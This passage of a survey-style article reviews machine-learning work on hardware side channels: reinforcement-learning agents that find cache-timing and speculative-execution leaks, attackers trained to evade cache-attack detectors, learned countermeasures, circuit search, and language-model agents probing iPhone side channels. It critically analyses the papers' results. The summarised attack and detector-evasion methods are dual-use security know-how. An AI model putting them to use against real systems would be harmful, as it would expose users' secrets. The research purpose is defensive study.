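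AutoCAT and Carré's network automate different parts of an attack. AutoCAT's agent looks for a way to make a cache leak information, and it can get immediate feedback from a simulator on whether a guess was right. Carré's network interprets a leak that people already knew how to produce, and it could learn from labeled examples because the correct list of operations was available.

### Penalising useless actions

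One AutoCAT training run took more than two hours on Nakanishi and Akiyama's server, which had 80 processor cores and a graphics card. Each run finds only one attack, so a chip designer who wants to find all of a cache's weaknesses has to repeat it many times. Nakanishi and Akiyama noticed that many of the agent's actions left the cache unchanged, such as flushing a block that wasn't in it. They called these actions useless and gave the agent a small extra penalty for each one.

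Training time fell by an average of 4.84% across 16 set-ups, each run ten times, but results ranged from a 28% decrease to a 57% increase. Training on the seventeenth and largest set-up never reached the required 100% accuracy. The table shows the share of useless actions and the total number of actions, before and after the change, for five of the 16 set-ups.

| Simulated cache | Useless before | Useless after | Actions before | Actions after | Training time |
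|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 8 lines, with flushing | 37.66% | 36.81% | 2.2 million | 2.0 million | 28% less |
| One set of 8 lines, with stream prefetcher | 36.75% | 32.97% | 4.4 million | 4.9 million | 27% less |
| One set of 4 lines, with flushing and shared memory | 35.61% | 32.49% | 2.5 million | 5.0 million | less |
| Four sets of 2 lines | 43.08% | 32.69% | 6.1 million | 10.9 million | about 9% more |
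| Eight sets of 1 line | 16.32% | not given | 44.1 million | did not converge | 57% more |

According to the abstract, the method reduces the number of useless actions by up to 43.08%. In the detailed results, however, 43.08% is the share of useless actions before the method was applied, in the set-up with four sets of two lines. That share fell by 10.39 percentage points, the largest drop in any set-up, but training took longer. The share rose in five set-ups.

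Other results are also hard to reconcile. The paper's table lists the cache with eight sets of one line as failing to converge with the new penalty, but the text gives it a training time and includes it in the average. Nakanishi and Akiyama attribute the slower training on four sets of two lines to the larger number of actions, yet they report that training became faster on one of the four-line caches even though its number of actions doubled. These inconsistencies matter because the average saving is only 4.84%.

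The definition of a useless action may be part of the problem. When the agent reloads a block and gets a hit, the cache contents may not change, but the agent learns that the victim did not push that block out, which is the kind of evidence it needs. Nakanishi and Akiyama suspect that the penalty sometimes discourages useful actions, such as making sure the cache is empty before the victim runs. The method also works only in simulation so far, because checking the state of a real cache can change it.

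### Other parts of the processor

Most automated searches for leaks elsewhere in a processor don't use reinforcement learning. *ProcReverser* (2026), which describes a team of software agents for reverse-engineering processors, lists several earlier tools, including Osiris and Revizor. Osiris generates and tests short instruction sequences to find timing differences. Revizor looks for violations of the rules a processor should follow when it runs instructions before it is clear whether they're needed. *Attacking Slicing Network via Side-channel Reinforcement Learning Attack* (2024) does use reinforcement learning, but to attack network slices, which are separate virtual networks on shared equipment.

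The closest successor to AutoCAT is μRL, by Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), which searches for flaws in speculative execution. Modern processors save time by starting on later instructions before determining whether they are needed. If they are not, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache that another program can detect by timing. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited such traces. μRL's PPO agent assembles sequences of up to ten instructions and runs them on a real processor. The reward rises when the processor discards a lot of work and rises further when test data leaks through the cache.

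The agent chooses from far more actions than AutoCAT does, with 12,598 instructions on one Intel processor and 3,996 on a newer one. The longest training runs took 4.5 and 10.5 days. Tol and colleagues examined the agent's results by hand and identified eight types of leakage that they believe were previously undocumented. Three appeared on the older processor and seven on the newer one, including two that appeared on both. The average reward rose during training, but they report no random search of the same length, so it is unclear how many of the eight a simpler method would have found.

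Tol and colleagues also showed that one of the new mechanisms could read protected kernel memory. They first switched off Linux's protection against Meltdown, and the secret was a value they had chosen in advance, not a key. The search ran with all available kernel protections switched on, so the mechanisms exist on a protected system. Tol and colleagues did not look for ordinary software that an attacker could exploit through these mechanisms.

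## Attackers and detectors trained against each other

A detector monitors how programs use the cache and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like a cache-timing attack, so that the attack can be stopped while it is running. Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, explains that new cache designs cannot be fitted to processors already in use and that protective software slows a machine down all the time, whereas a detector lets the machine switch on its protection only during an attack. But the detector has to recognise attacks its designers have never seen, and Luo and colleagues used AutoCAT's agent to test whether existing detectors can do so.

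### Two detectors that an agent evaded

Luo and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell the memory accesses of ordinary benchmark programs from those of a textbook attack. Its input, modelled on a published detector called Cyclone, is a count of how often two programs take turns using the same cache line. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on examples kept out of its training, it was right 98.8% of the time.

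For this test, the attacker had to guess many secrets in a row so that its data rate could be measured in guesses per step. The figures for the two agents are averages over three training runs.

| Attacker | Guesses per step | Guesses that were right | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook attack | 0.163 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Agent trained without the detector | 0.228 | 99.8% | 71.5% |
| Agent penalised for being caught | 0.168 | 99.8% | 0.3% |

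The agent trained without the detector still evaded it more than a quarter of the time, because its attacks differed from the textbook attack. The detection rate varied widely between training runs, from 34% to 91%. When the agent was trained with a penalty for being detected, the detector was practically useless against it. Evading detection reduced the agent's data rate by about 26%, but it was still slightly faster than the textbook attack. The detector's validation accuracy did not reflect this weakness, because the validation traces contained the same textbook attack as the training traces.

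The other test used autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles itself a few places later. A series that strictly alternates between two events has an autocorrelation of 1 at a distance of two places. Many cache attacks produce this kind of pattern because attacker and victim keep pushing each other's data out of the cache. A detector called CC-Hunter checks for it. Luo and colleagues' version raises an alarm when the autocorrelation at any distance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.75.

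The highest autocorrelation in an episode averaged 0.973 for the textbook attack and 0.933 for an agent trained without regard to autocorrelation. When training included a penalty for high autocorrelation, the average fell to 0.519 and the agent lost only about 6% of its data rate. Luo and colleagues conclude that this agent would probably escape detection, but they give no detection rate, so some of its episodes may still have exceeded the threshold.

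In both tests the agent could practise against the detector without limit. A real attacker would need a copy of the detector to do this, but anyone who can buy the protected processor may have one. Luo and colleagues concluded that training a detector on fixed recordings is not enough.

### Pools of past opponents

In *MACTA*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), including most of the AutoCAT team, trained the detector as well as the attacker. In half of the training episodes, an attacker shares a simulated cache with a victim. In the other half, two harmless programs replay recorded memory accesses. The detector sees every access by both programs, including the cache set used and whether it was a hit, but isn't told whether either program is an attacker. At each step it either waits or raises the alarm, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 64 steps.

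A correct alarm earns the detector one point for every step that remains. A false alarm costs 320 points, and each secret the attacker guesses costs 10. At step 12, then, a correct alarm is worth 52 points. If q is the probability that an attack is under way, and leaving aside the guesses an alarm would prevent, raising it pays only when

52q > 320(1 − q)

or when q is above 86%. This reward teaches the detector to be cautious about false alarms, even at the price of missing some attacks.

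The obvious way to train the two sides is in turns, each learning to beat the other's latest version. But both can keep changing without getting better, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who has just met rock learns to play paper, the opponent answers with scissors, and the first player goes back to rock. Cui and colleagues trained detectors this way for comparison. Such a detector had learned to recognise only one opponent. It caught 98.3% of attacks by the attacker it had trained against, but only 6.4% of those by attackers from other runs of the same procedure and 0.9% of textbook attacks.

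MACTA uses fictitious play, a 1951 method from game theory in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. The attacker trains first, for 150,000 steps, and stores five copies of itself at regular intervals. The detector then trains against those copies and stores five of its own. After 18 rounds, each side has a pool of about 90 past versions. Each side trains against opponents drawn at random from the other's whole pool, with old and new versions equally likely, so a detector that forgets an old attack loses points when that attack returns.

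The attacker and the detector each use a small transformer, as AutoCAT's agent does, and in this case it reads a history of up to 64 events. In a separate test on attackers alone, a multilayer perceptron of similar size failed to learn an effective attack, but an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, succeeded. The task therefore seems to need a network designed for sequences, though not necessarily a transformer.

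Training against a mixture can also make a defender weaker against an individual attacker. McFadden and colleagues measured this in a different setting, a simulated office network in which an agent defends 13 computers. Scores are negative, and zero is perfect. A defender trained only against an attacker that heads straight for the most important server scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against both scored −40.2 and −79.2 respectively, so its worst score was better. Its average was not clearly better when the test mixed the two attackers. It scored −60.2, and the defender trained against one attacker scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

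### What the detectors caught

The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught, and the last column shows how often it flagged harmless programs. The trained attackers and detectors come from different training runs, so none of them had been trained against each other. Cyclone appears in two versions, one trained only on harmless programs and the other also trained on the textbook attack.

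| Detector | Textbook attack | AutoCAT | Attacker trained in turns | MACTA attacker | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Hunter | 37.7% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 16.4% | 27.6% |
| Cyclone, harmless programs only | 0.0% | 55.8% | 33.6% | 9.0% | 19.3% |
| Cyclone, with textbook attack | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Detector trained in turns | 0.9% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| MACTA detector | 97.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 31.2% | 1.1% |

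The strongest result is that MACTA's detector caught the textbook attack 97.8% of the time without having trained on it, nearly as often as the version of Cyclone that had. It also raised the alarm quickly, after about 16 steps on average. One attack on this cache usually takes 12 steps, so the attacker would often learn one secret before the alarm, but seldom many.

The detector caught fewer than a third of attacks by attackers also trained with MACTA, and the figure varied greatly between attacker-detector pairs. These attackers gave up some speed to avoid detection. With no detector present, they made 4.3 correct guesses per episode, compared with 5.2 for AutoCAT's agent and 3.0 for the textbook attack.

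According to the paper's abstract, MACTA's attackers evade an unseen state-of-the-art detector up to 99% of the time. That figure is for the version of Cyclone trained on the textbook attack. AutoCAT's agent, which had not learned to evade any detector, escaped the same version every time, so the figure reflects Cyclone's weakness more than the attackers' skill. The other version of Cyclone provides better evidence of stealth, since it caught 55.8% of AutoCAT's attacks but only 9.0% of MACTA's. However, it flagged harmless programs more than twice as often as it flagged MACTA's attackers.

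The test may also have been unfair to the older detectors. Cui and colleagues wrote their own versions of both, and they acknowledge that 64 steps are too few for CC-Hunter to detect a repeating pattern. Cyclone's first version raised a false alarm every time on one pair of harmless programs, but raised none when the researchers shifted the start of one program by 31 steps. AutoCAT's agent completely escaped the other version of Cyclone in this test, but a similar classifier caught it 71.5% of the time in Luo and colleagues' own experiment, which used a smaller cache.

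A false-alarm rate of 1.1% per episode of 64 memory accesses means that a detector running continuously would stop a harmless program about once every 5,800 accesses, which a modern processor completes in a tiny fraction of a second. A usable detector would have to wait for many suspicious stretches before acting, which would give the attacker more time. Cui and colleagues found that most of the false alarms came from short stretches in which a harmless program happened to use memory as an attack would. More training may not remove such errors.

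### A fresh attacker against a finished detector

A deployed detector stays the same until its next update, while attackers can keep learning. Cui and colleagues simulated this by freezing MACTA's detector and training a new attacker against it from scratch. The new attacker took longer to find a working attack and eventually made about four correct guesses per episode, compared with about five without a detector. This is the 20% reduction in data rate that the abstract reports.

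Reducing the attacker's data rate to 80% is only a modest gain for the defender. The key's length is fixed, so the attacker needs only 25% more time to collect the same number of observations. Kosasih describes earlier work by Jiang and colleagues on Intel's protected memory areas, where an attacker who took as little as one bit from each run of the victim program could stay undetected and still recover the whole secret.

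It is also unclear how much of the 20% is due to joint training. Luo and colleagues' classifier, trained only on fixed recordings, had already reduced their agent's data rate by 26%. The two figures were measured on different caches, with guesses counted differently, so they don't show that the simpler detector was better. Cui and colleagues could have settled the question by freezing Cyclone and training a new attacker against it in the same way, but they report this test only for MACTA's own detectors, after nine and 18 rounds. The later detector slowed the attacker more, which suggests that the additional rounds helped. But Cui and colleagues also noticed that, as training went on, detectors began to miss some past attacks they had learned to detect, and there is no guarantee that training will converge.

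### Simulated detectors, real processors

Cui and colleagues used CacheQuery, the tool that had connected AutoCAT to real caches, to replay MACTA's attacks from the simulator on two Intel processors. With no detector running, the guesses were right in 100% and 99.97% of 10,000 episodes. In the simulator, the attackers evaded Cyclone more than 99% of the time, but MACTA's own detector caught 31.2% of them. Nakanishi and Akiyama combine these separate experiments in their summary of MACTA when they write that its attacks remain effective on real hardware and evade the trained detector more than 99% of the time.

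No detector in the study ran on a real processor. MACTA's detector requires data on every program's cache accesses, which existing chips don't provide. Cui and colleagues say the necessary hardware changes would be prohibitively expensive for an experiment, though they expect a manufacturer could build the network into a chip at reasonable cost. The simulated cache had only eight lines, and no episode combined an attack with an unrelated program running at the same time. Real machines run many programs at once, so the detection and false-alarm rates could differ there.

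### Detectors that meet only known attacks

Designers of detectors worried about evasion before AutoCAT. *PerSpectron* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built into the processor and argues that most of these attacks are hard to disguise because they depend on precise timing. It also suggests choosing at random among several detectors so that an attacker can't adapt to one. AutoCAT's results count against the argument about timing, although Luo and colleagues did not test PerSpectron. PerSpectron's successor, *EVAX* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022), adds artificially generated evasive attacks to the training data. Cui and colleagues object that examples generated by methods like this stay close to known attacks, while a reinforcement learner can find quite different ones.

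Most proposed detectors use less information than these. They read performance counters, registers that manufacturers added to help with debugging by counting events such as cache misses. Kosasih examined 48 papers on such detectors. Most of the proposals assume an attacker who runs some variant of a published example and makes no attempt to hide. In that study, attacks hidden inside an ordinary program escaped two publicly available detectors and a third that Kosasih had built, which had recognised the published examples with perfect accuracy. *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* (Kosasih, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extended the criticism.

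The 2024 study found no statistically significant difference between the counter values of an ordinary program and those of the same program with an attack hidden in it. If that holds generally, joint training can't make these detectors work, because it can't supply information that the counters don't record. MACTA's detector may have done better partly because it received every access from the simulator.

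Detectors from 2025 and 2026 have better inputs in some cases, but none appears to have faced an attacker that learns. *ANTMAN* (Hassan, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2026) monitors signals inside BOOM, an open-source processor, instead of counters. It detects a related attack that reads secrets from the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which way a program will go next. The detector follows 16 rules that an algorithm extracted from recorded attacks. It raised no false alarms, but was tested for them on only seven standard benchmarks in a simulation. It also caught a previously unseen variant of the attack. The researchers put attacks hidden in harmless programs outside the scope of the work. *DRsam* (2025) reports a robust detector for another family of attacks, flush+fault, after testing it on all the variants of that family.

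*WaitWatcher & WaitGuard* comes closer to an adaptive test. Its detector works on existing processors and uses instructions that let a program wait for a change at a chosen memory address. It recognises cache-flushing attacks with over 99.9% accuracy, even on a busy machine, and also catches hidden attacks of this type that evade performance counters. Those attacks were designed to fool the counters, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do after studying WaitGuard.

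In *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, Kotha (2026) ran versions of Spectre, an attack that exploits speculative execution, on real Intel, ARM and AMD chips, using four ways of pacing the attack and four levels of background activity. Kotha concludes that detectors with fixed thresholds fail under such changes. Part of the problem is that chips differ even when running harmless programs. The median share of last-level cache requests that missed during these programs was 69% on an Intel chip but 92% on an AMD one. Nearly all such requests missed on every chip during one attack, so the AMD chip leaves much less room for a threshold. The pacing followed schedules fixed in advance, and an attacker that learns might evade detection more effectively.

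These studies test a detector against a list of attacks, sometimes a long one. An attacker trained against the detector gives a more realistic measure of its robustness, because training searches for weaknesses in that particular design. If the attacker evades the detector, that demonstrates a weakness, but if it fails, a better agent or a longer training run might still succeed. Luo and colleagues say that AutoCAT can't prove a defence secure.

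### Defences that don't need to recognise an attack

A structural defence changes the cache so that one program's activity reveals less to another. It works the same way whether or not anyone is attacking, so an attacker gains nothing by looking harmless. *So, You Think You Know All About Secure Randomized Caches?* (2025) reviews a large group of these designs, which randomise which cache set each address belongs to. This makes it harder for an attacker to work out which of its own addresses compete with the victim's.

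Structural defences can fail too, as the partition-locked cache did against AutoCAT's agent. Luo and colleagues also tried caches that assigned addresses to sets by a random but fixed rule, and after training on a given cache, the agent found working attacks there as well. Many newer randomised designs are more elaborate. An agent can test them just as it tests a detector, and if it finds a leak, the designers can repair the cache itself instead of teaching a detector to recognise one more attack.

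## Reinforcement learning for choosing countermeasures

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Design of Side-Channel Countermeasures*, Rijsdijk, Wu and Perin (2022) used a Q-learning agent to choose countermeasures. The agent is similar to the one used to design attack networks, but its reward rises when a neural network fails to find the key.

### Four countermeasures and a budget

The agent can combine up to four kinds of hiding. Desynchronisation shifts a whole trace by one random amount. Random delays interrupt the program at random points with dummy instructions. Clock jitter makes the chip's clock unsteady, so the spacing between operations varies. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every sample without changing the timing. Rijsdijk and colleagues applied these by computer to the two standard ASCAD windows, rather than building them into a chip, so the hiding adds to the protection from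 masking.

The agent has a budget of 5, and each countermeasure it chooses uses some of it. A shift of up to 5 samples uses 0.5, and a shift of up to 50 uses all 5. Noise covers the same range, and random delays start at 1.15. For the strongest clock jitter, the printed formula gives 12.8 but the text gives 5, probably because the formula multiplies where it should divide. If the experiments used the printed formula, only the weakest jitter would fit within the budget. Rijsdijk and colleagues concede that the budget and the values assigned to countermeasures are arbitrary, but expect designers to replace them with real costs.

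The reward turns the earlier one for attack networks upside down. If the network finds the key within 2,000 traces,

R = (2.5 − t′ − GE′₁₀ − 0.5 · GE′₅₀) / 3

and if it does not,

R = (2.5 − GE′₁₀ − 0.5 · GE′₅₀ + 0.5 · c′) / 3

where c′ is the share of the budget left over. The other terms have the same meaning as before, so they are large when the attack goes well. When the network does no better than blind guessing, both guessing entropy terms are zero and the second formula reduces to

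R = 1 − cost / 30

No set of countermeasures can earn more than this at a given cost.

### The winning sets were single countermeasures

The attacks used eight convolutional networks that the earlier Q-learning search had designed. The table shows the best countermeasure against each network. Rijsdijk and colleagues don't report the guessing entropy, so the last column gives the values implied by the rewards. These values hold after both 200 and 1,000 traces. Blind guessing gives about 128.

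| Traces and leakage model | Network's parameters | Traces needed without hiding | Best countermeasure | Cost | Reward | Guessing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key, Hamming weight | 8,480 | 1,246 | Shift of up to 10 samples | 1.00 | 0.967 | about 128 or more |
| Fixed key, Hamming weight | 5,566 | 906 | Random delays | 1.15 | 0.962 | about 128 or more |
| Fixed key, identity | 79,439 | 202 | Random delays | 1.30 | 0.957 | about 128 or more |
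| Fixed key, identity | 1,282 | 242 | Random delays | 1.15 | 0.962 | about 128 or more |
| Random keys, Hamming weight | 9,093 | 1,264 | Random delays | 1.30 | 0.940 | about 115 or more |
| Random keys, Hamming weight | 15,241 | 911 | Random delays | 1.45 | 0.952 | about 128 or more |
| Random keys, identity | 70,492 | 490 | Random delays | 1.75 | 0.942 | about 128 or more |
| Random keys, identity | 3,298 | 1,018 | Random delays | 1.15 | 0.962 | about 128 or more |

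The paper aims to find good combinations of countermeasures, but each winner is a single countermeasure. Once one low-overhead countermeasure reduces the network to guessing, a second only adds overhead, which the reward penalizes.

This also casts doubt on the need for an agent. Three of the winning sets contain only the random delay with the lowest cost, 1.15, and only five sets cost less. A designer who tested sets in order of increasing cost would have found each of these winners on the sixth try, because no set with a higher cost could earn a higher reward. The agent's three searches took 196 to 309 hours each. Rijsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that random search can reach similar goals and argue that their agent is more consistent, but they leave the comparison to future work. The average reward did rise in most runs as the agent made fewer random choices, though in one run it was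 above 0.8 from the start and never improved.

### Why shifts in time did most of the work

Seven of the eight winning countermeasures are random delays and the other is a shift, so all eight disturb the timing of the signal. No noise countermeasure won, although the weakest noise setting had a cost of only 0.5 and would have earned a reward of 0.983 if it had reduced a network to guessing.

Noise leaves the leakage at the same samples, so the network can still learn which ones matter, and the attacker can average out the noise by combining evidence from more traces. A shift moves the leakage to a different sample in each trace, so a network that relies on fixed positions reads the wrong samples. Convolution and pooling help, but seven of the eight networks had only one convolutional layer, and Rijsdijk and colleagues suspect this is why a small shift was enough to stop the first network.

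Random delays are harder to undo than a shift because each delay moves only the part of the trace that comes after it, whereas a shift moves the whole trace by the same amount. With random delays, the distance between two points in the trace varies from one trace to the next, which matters for a masked program because the attacker has to combine the leakage of two shares.

Part of the effect may come from the simulation. Delays make a trace longer, and Rijsdijk and colleagues cut each trace back to its original length, so some of the leakage may have fallen outside the window. A real attacker could record for longer. The simulation also decides at every sample whether to insert a delay, while a real chip would insert one between instructions. Even the setting with the lowest overhead, a 10% probability, produces about 70 interruptions in a window of 700 samples. The low overhead in the simulation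 is therefore weak evidence of the overhead of random delays on a chip.

### One failed attack proves little

Rijsdijk and colleagues point out that it is harder to show that a countermeasure works than that an attack does. A researcher can demonstrate an attack just by recovering the key and counting the traces needed, but testing a countermeasure would ideally mean trying every possible attack, which is impossible.

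Their own experiment illustrates the problem. They had tuned the networks on traces without added hiding and did not redesign them for the altered traces. They say they did not know in advance which countermeasures would win and did not want to optimise the attack and the countermeasures at once. But their earlier search had found a network that recovered the fixed key within 2,000 traces despite shifts of up to 50 samples, using the same leakage model as the table's first row. The winning shift of up to 10 samples would therefore probably have failed against that network.

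The 2,000-trace limit also makes a defence look stronger than it is. Two of the networks needed about 1,250 traces even without hiding, so a countermeasure that raised that number by 60% would count as stopping the attack. The winning sets did much better than that, but the limit helps explain why nearly every set the agent tried on the fixed-key traces seemed to work. As with cache detectors, a stricter test would let the attacker adapt to each defence.

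### Hiding on real chips

Simulated hiding may also differ from real hiding. Galli, Chiari and Zoni argue in *Chameleon* (2025) that artificial models in the available open data sets prevent a realistic assessment. Their data set contains power traces from a processor that implements four kinds of hiding, including random delays and a clock that keeps changing frequency.

*Deep Learning Against Obfuscation*, a doctoral thesis by Galli (2026), shows that attacks can succeed on simulated shifts but fail on a real chip with a varying clock. Galli tested two older deep learning attacks on ASCAD traces with simulated shifts of up to 100 samples, and on traces from a real chip that switched at random between six clock frequencies. On the simulated shifts, the attacks reached guessing entropies of 1.05 and 2.4, counting ranks from 1, so they had almost always found the key byte. On the real chip,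 the guessing entropies were 99 and 114, close to blind guessing.

An evaluator who stopped there might have passed the chip. Galli then built a new attack, Owl, in which a network estimates the clock frequency at each moment and software uses the estimates to stretch or compress the trace to a common speed. An ordinary template attack on the adjusted traces found the key byte with fewer than 300 traces.

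Galli also measured how the design of the clock affects classical attacks. When the frequency varied only between 38.4 and 39.5 MHz, a correlation attack recovered the whole key with 5,000 traces after some averaging. With a range of 25 to 75 MHz, the attack failed even with 100,000 traces. Increasing the number of frequencies within that wider range from six to 401 made little difference. The thesis also proposes Rabbit, a clock circuit that changes frequency at random and resisted all the advanced attacks in its tests. A person, not a learning system, designed Rabbit. Galli leaves combining hiding with masking to future work.

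These measurements support the agent's preference for countermeasures that disturb timing, but they don't show that such defences last. *Hound* (2024) includes a successful attack on a processor that switched among 760 frequencies, about 41 times per encryption. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024) describes a successful attack on a processor that inserted random instructions between the program's own. That kind of countermeasure won seven of the agent's eight searches.

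### ASCENT: searching for a circuit that leaks less

Designers can also reduce leakage by changing the circuit itself. Chip design software can turn a description of what a circuit should do into many different networks of logic gates, which compute the same function but differ in size, speed and power use. In *ASCENT*, Bhandari, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) searched for the networks that best resist a power attack.

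In Bhandari and colleagues' system, a recipe is a series of 18 steps, each chosen from 13 transformations, so there are about 10²⁰ possible recipes. Scoring one takes about six hours, because the software has to build the circuit, add the countermeasure, simulate the circuit's power use and attack it. Bhandari and colleagues noticed that circuits that resisted attack better before a countermeasure was added also resisted it better afterwards. They therefore trained a model on 1,000 unprotected circuits to predict, from the kinds of gate in a circuit, how many traces an attack would need. Each prediction takes a tenth of a second.

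Monte-Carlo tree search then looks for promising recipes. It treats each step as a branch in a tree and follows the branch with the highest value of

average reward + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch itself, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 20. A branch with an average reward of 0.6 after 15 visits has a value of 1.05, and one with an average of 0.4 after five visits has a value of 1.17. The search takes the second branch because it knows less about it.

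Bhandari and colleagues chose tree search over reinforcement learning because a circuit can be scored only once it is finished. Agents that optimise circuits for size or speed usually receive a reward after each step, such as for making the circuit shallower, but no such intermediate reward predicts resistance to an attack. A delayed reward does not rule out reinforcement learning, however, since the Q-learning agents in side-channel work also receive their reward only at the end.

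The table shows how many simulated traces a correlation attack needed. QuadSeal and exhaustive logic balancing are existing countermeasures that duplicate parts of the circuit so that its power use depends less on the data.

| Method | AES alone | With QuadSeal | With logic balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,800 | 12,500 | 28,000 |
| Simulated annealing | 4,900 | 17,500 | 42,000 |
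| Tree search without the predictor | 5,300 | 18,500 | 47,000 |
| ASCENT | 9,100 | 42,500 | 87,000 |
| ASCENT's extra area | 6.2% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| ASCENT's extra delay | 7.1% | 12.9% | 22.2% |

Simulated annealing is a simpler search that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it proceeds. Tree search alone beat it by only 6% to 12%. Most of the gain came with the predictor, which let ASCENT examine 1,460 recipes in three days, while the searches without it examined at most about 110. Simulated annealing might have gained as much from the same predictor, but Bhandari and colleagues report no such test. The three days exclude about 30 days spent collecting the predictor's training data.

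The roughly threefold improvement applies to one attack on simulated static power, which a circuit draws even when nothing switches. A neural-network profiling attack might find leakage that a correlation attack misses, and a manufactured chip might behave differently from the simulation.

### Finding the moments that leak

Gammell and colleagues developed Adversarial Leakage Localization, a method for finding where a chip leaks so that designers can repair that part instead of protecting the whole chip. It trains a neural network to predict a secret value from a trace while a second component erases individual samples to make the prediction fail. The second component can erase only a limited amount, so it must concentrate on the samples that help the network most.

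Erasing a sample with probability γ carries a penalty of γ / (1 − γ). The penalty is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 9 when γ is 0.9, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. After training, the samples that leak most have the highest γ. The attacker and defender both learn by ordinary gradient methods, not reinforcement learning. This attacker keeps adapting as the defender changes, unlike the networks in the countermeasure experiment.

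Older methods train a network first and then check which samples it depends on. They can miss leakage that occurs in several places, because losing one sample barely affects the network if another carries the same information. In an artificial test with many redundant pairs of leaking samples, the new method handled up to 64 times as many pairs as the best earlier deep learning method.

On the masked ASCAD traces with random keys, the method found leakage from all three pairs of internal values that together reveal the secret, while the strongest competitor found only one pair clearly. Gammell and colleagues also compared its ranking of samples with one computed from the known masks. The correlation was 0.79 on the fixed-key traces, against 0.52 for the best competitor, and 0.60 on the random-key traces, against 0.42. On AES_HD it was much lower, at 0.22, though still the highest of the deep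 learning methods.

The experiments used existing recordings, so they don't show whether repairs at these places would have closed the leaks. Targeted repairs are possible in principle. For example, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025) describes an FPGA circuit that protects only specific bits. Attackers can also use the samples this method picks. A template attack on the fixed-key traces needed 459 traces with these samples and 642 with those picked by the closest competing method.

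### What masking can promise

With hiding, the evidence consists mostly of attacks that failed. Masking allows a mathematical argument that covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Mahfuz, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, give the general form, with d + 1 shares of a secret x:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_{d+1}

If the chip correctly draws the shares at random, any d of them are independent of x, so no neural network can learn x from those d shares alone. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner made a similar argument for whole circuits in *Private Circuits* (2003), assuming the attacker can read only a limited number of wires.

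A power trace contains some information about every share, so the argument holds only if the traces are also noisy. Suppose an attacker can guess each share of a one-bit secret with probability (1 + δ) / 2, where δ is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. If the errors are independent, combining the guesses for n shares gives the right secret with probability (1 + δⁿ) / 2. The number of traces needed grows roughly as 1 / δ²ⁿ. With δ at 0.1, that is about 100 traces for an unmasked bit, 10,000 for two shares and a million for three. With δ close to 1, extra shares add little protection. This fits the earlier results on ASCAD, where networks recovered masked key bytes from a single trace of a chip with little noise.

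The shares must also leak independently. If a chip stores share m in a register that held share y, the power it draws can depend on the Hamming distance between the two, which equals the Hamming weight of the secret. The chip can therefore leak the secret by recombining the shares, even if the masking is correct in theory. Designers have to check these assumptions by measurement, which is a narrower task than testing a defence against every attack. Hiding can supply some of the noise that masking needs, which is one reason to use both.

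### Learned defences have yet to reach a chip

Masking every gate in a circuit takes a lot of area and power. Mahfuz and colleagues trained a classifier on six small circuits to recognise the gates where masking helps most, then tested it on 11 larger ones. When the number of masked gates equalled the number of leaking ones, simulated leakage fell by 54% on average, against 45% for VALIANT, a tool with fixed rules. The classifier took about 66 seconds per circuit, compared with 421 for VALIANT. But the mathematical argument for masking doesn't cover the gates left unmasked, and they measured leakage without trying to recover a key.

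For software, *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* (2020) had already proposed choosing which dummy instructions to insert and exactly where, instead of inserting random ones throughout the program. There seems to be no published example from 2025 or 2026 of researchers building a learned hardware countermeasure into a chip and then attacking it.

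## Language-model agents that look for leakage

The agents described so far began with no knowledge of the systems they attacked or defended. A language model is trained on manuals, source code and published attacks, so it can suggest where a system might leak before anyone takes a measurement. Several groups have used such models to build agents that plan an investigation, run programs and interpret the output. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes separate work, in which the company's model found mathematical weaknesses in the signature scheme HAWK and a shortened version of AES without any device measurements.

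### A search for leaks on iPhones

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, a system that looks for ways one iPhone app can find out what the user is doing in another. The attacker's app asks for no special permission and poses as something harmless, such as an audio player, so that it can run in the background. iOS stops apps from reading each other's data, but any app can request certain statistics about the whole phone or time how long a small task takes. Both the statistics and the timings depend on what else the phone is doing.

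SCAgent first looks for activities worth spying on. An agent taps through an app, and a language model picks out the actions that would reveal something private. Few suitable agents existed for iPhones, so this step used the Android versions of the apps, and people matched the results to the iPhone versions. The agent examined 1,433 actions, and the researchers selected 18 for testing.

The search uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which receives a target activity, system documentation and a list of channels known from two earlier studies. It returns ten suggestions at a time, each with a signal and a way to measure it. The same model, in a separate role, then checks each suggestion against the documentation and what an ordinary background app is allowed to do.

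As its last check on a channel, SCAgent records short traces on a phone and accepts the channel only if a simple classifier does at least twice as well as guessing. With 100 apps, the classifier needs to be right only 2% of the time, so an accepted channel may be nearly useless on its own. The final tests are better evidence because they use recordings that were not used in the search.

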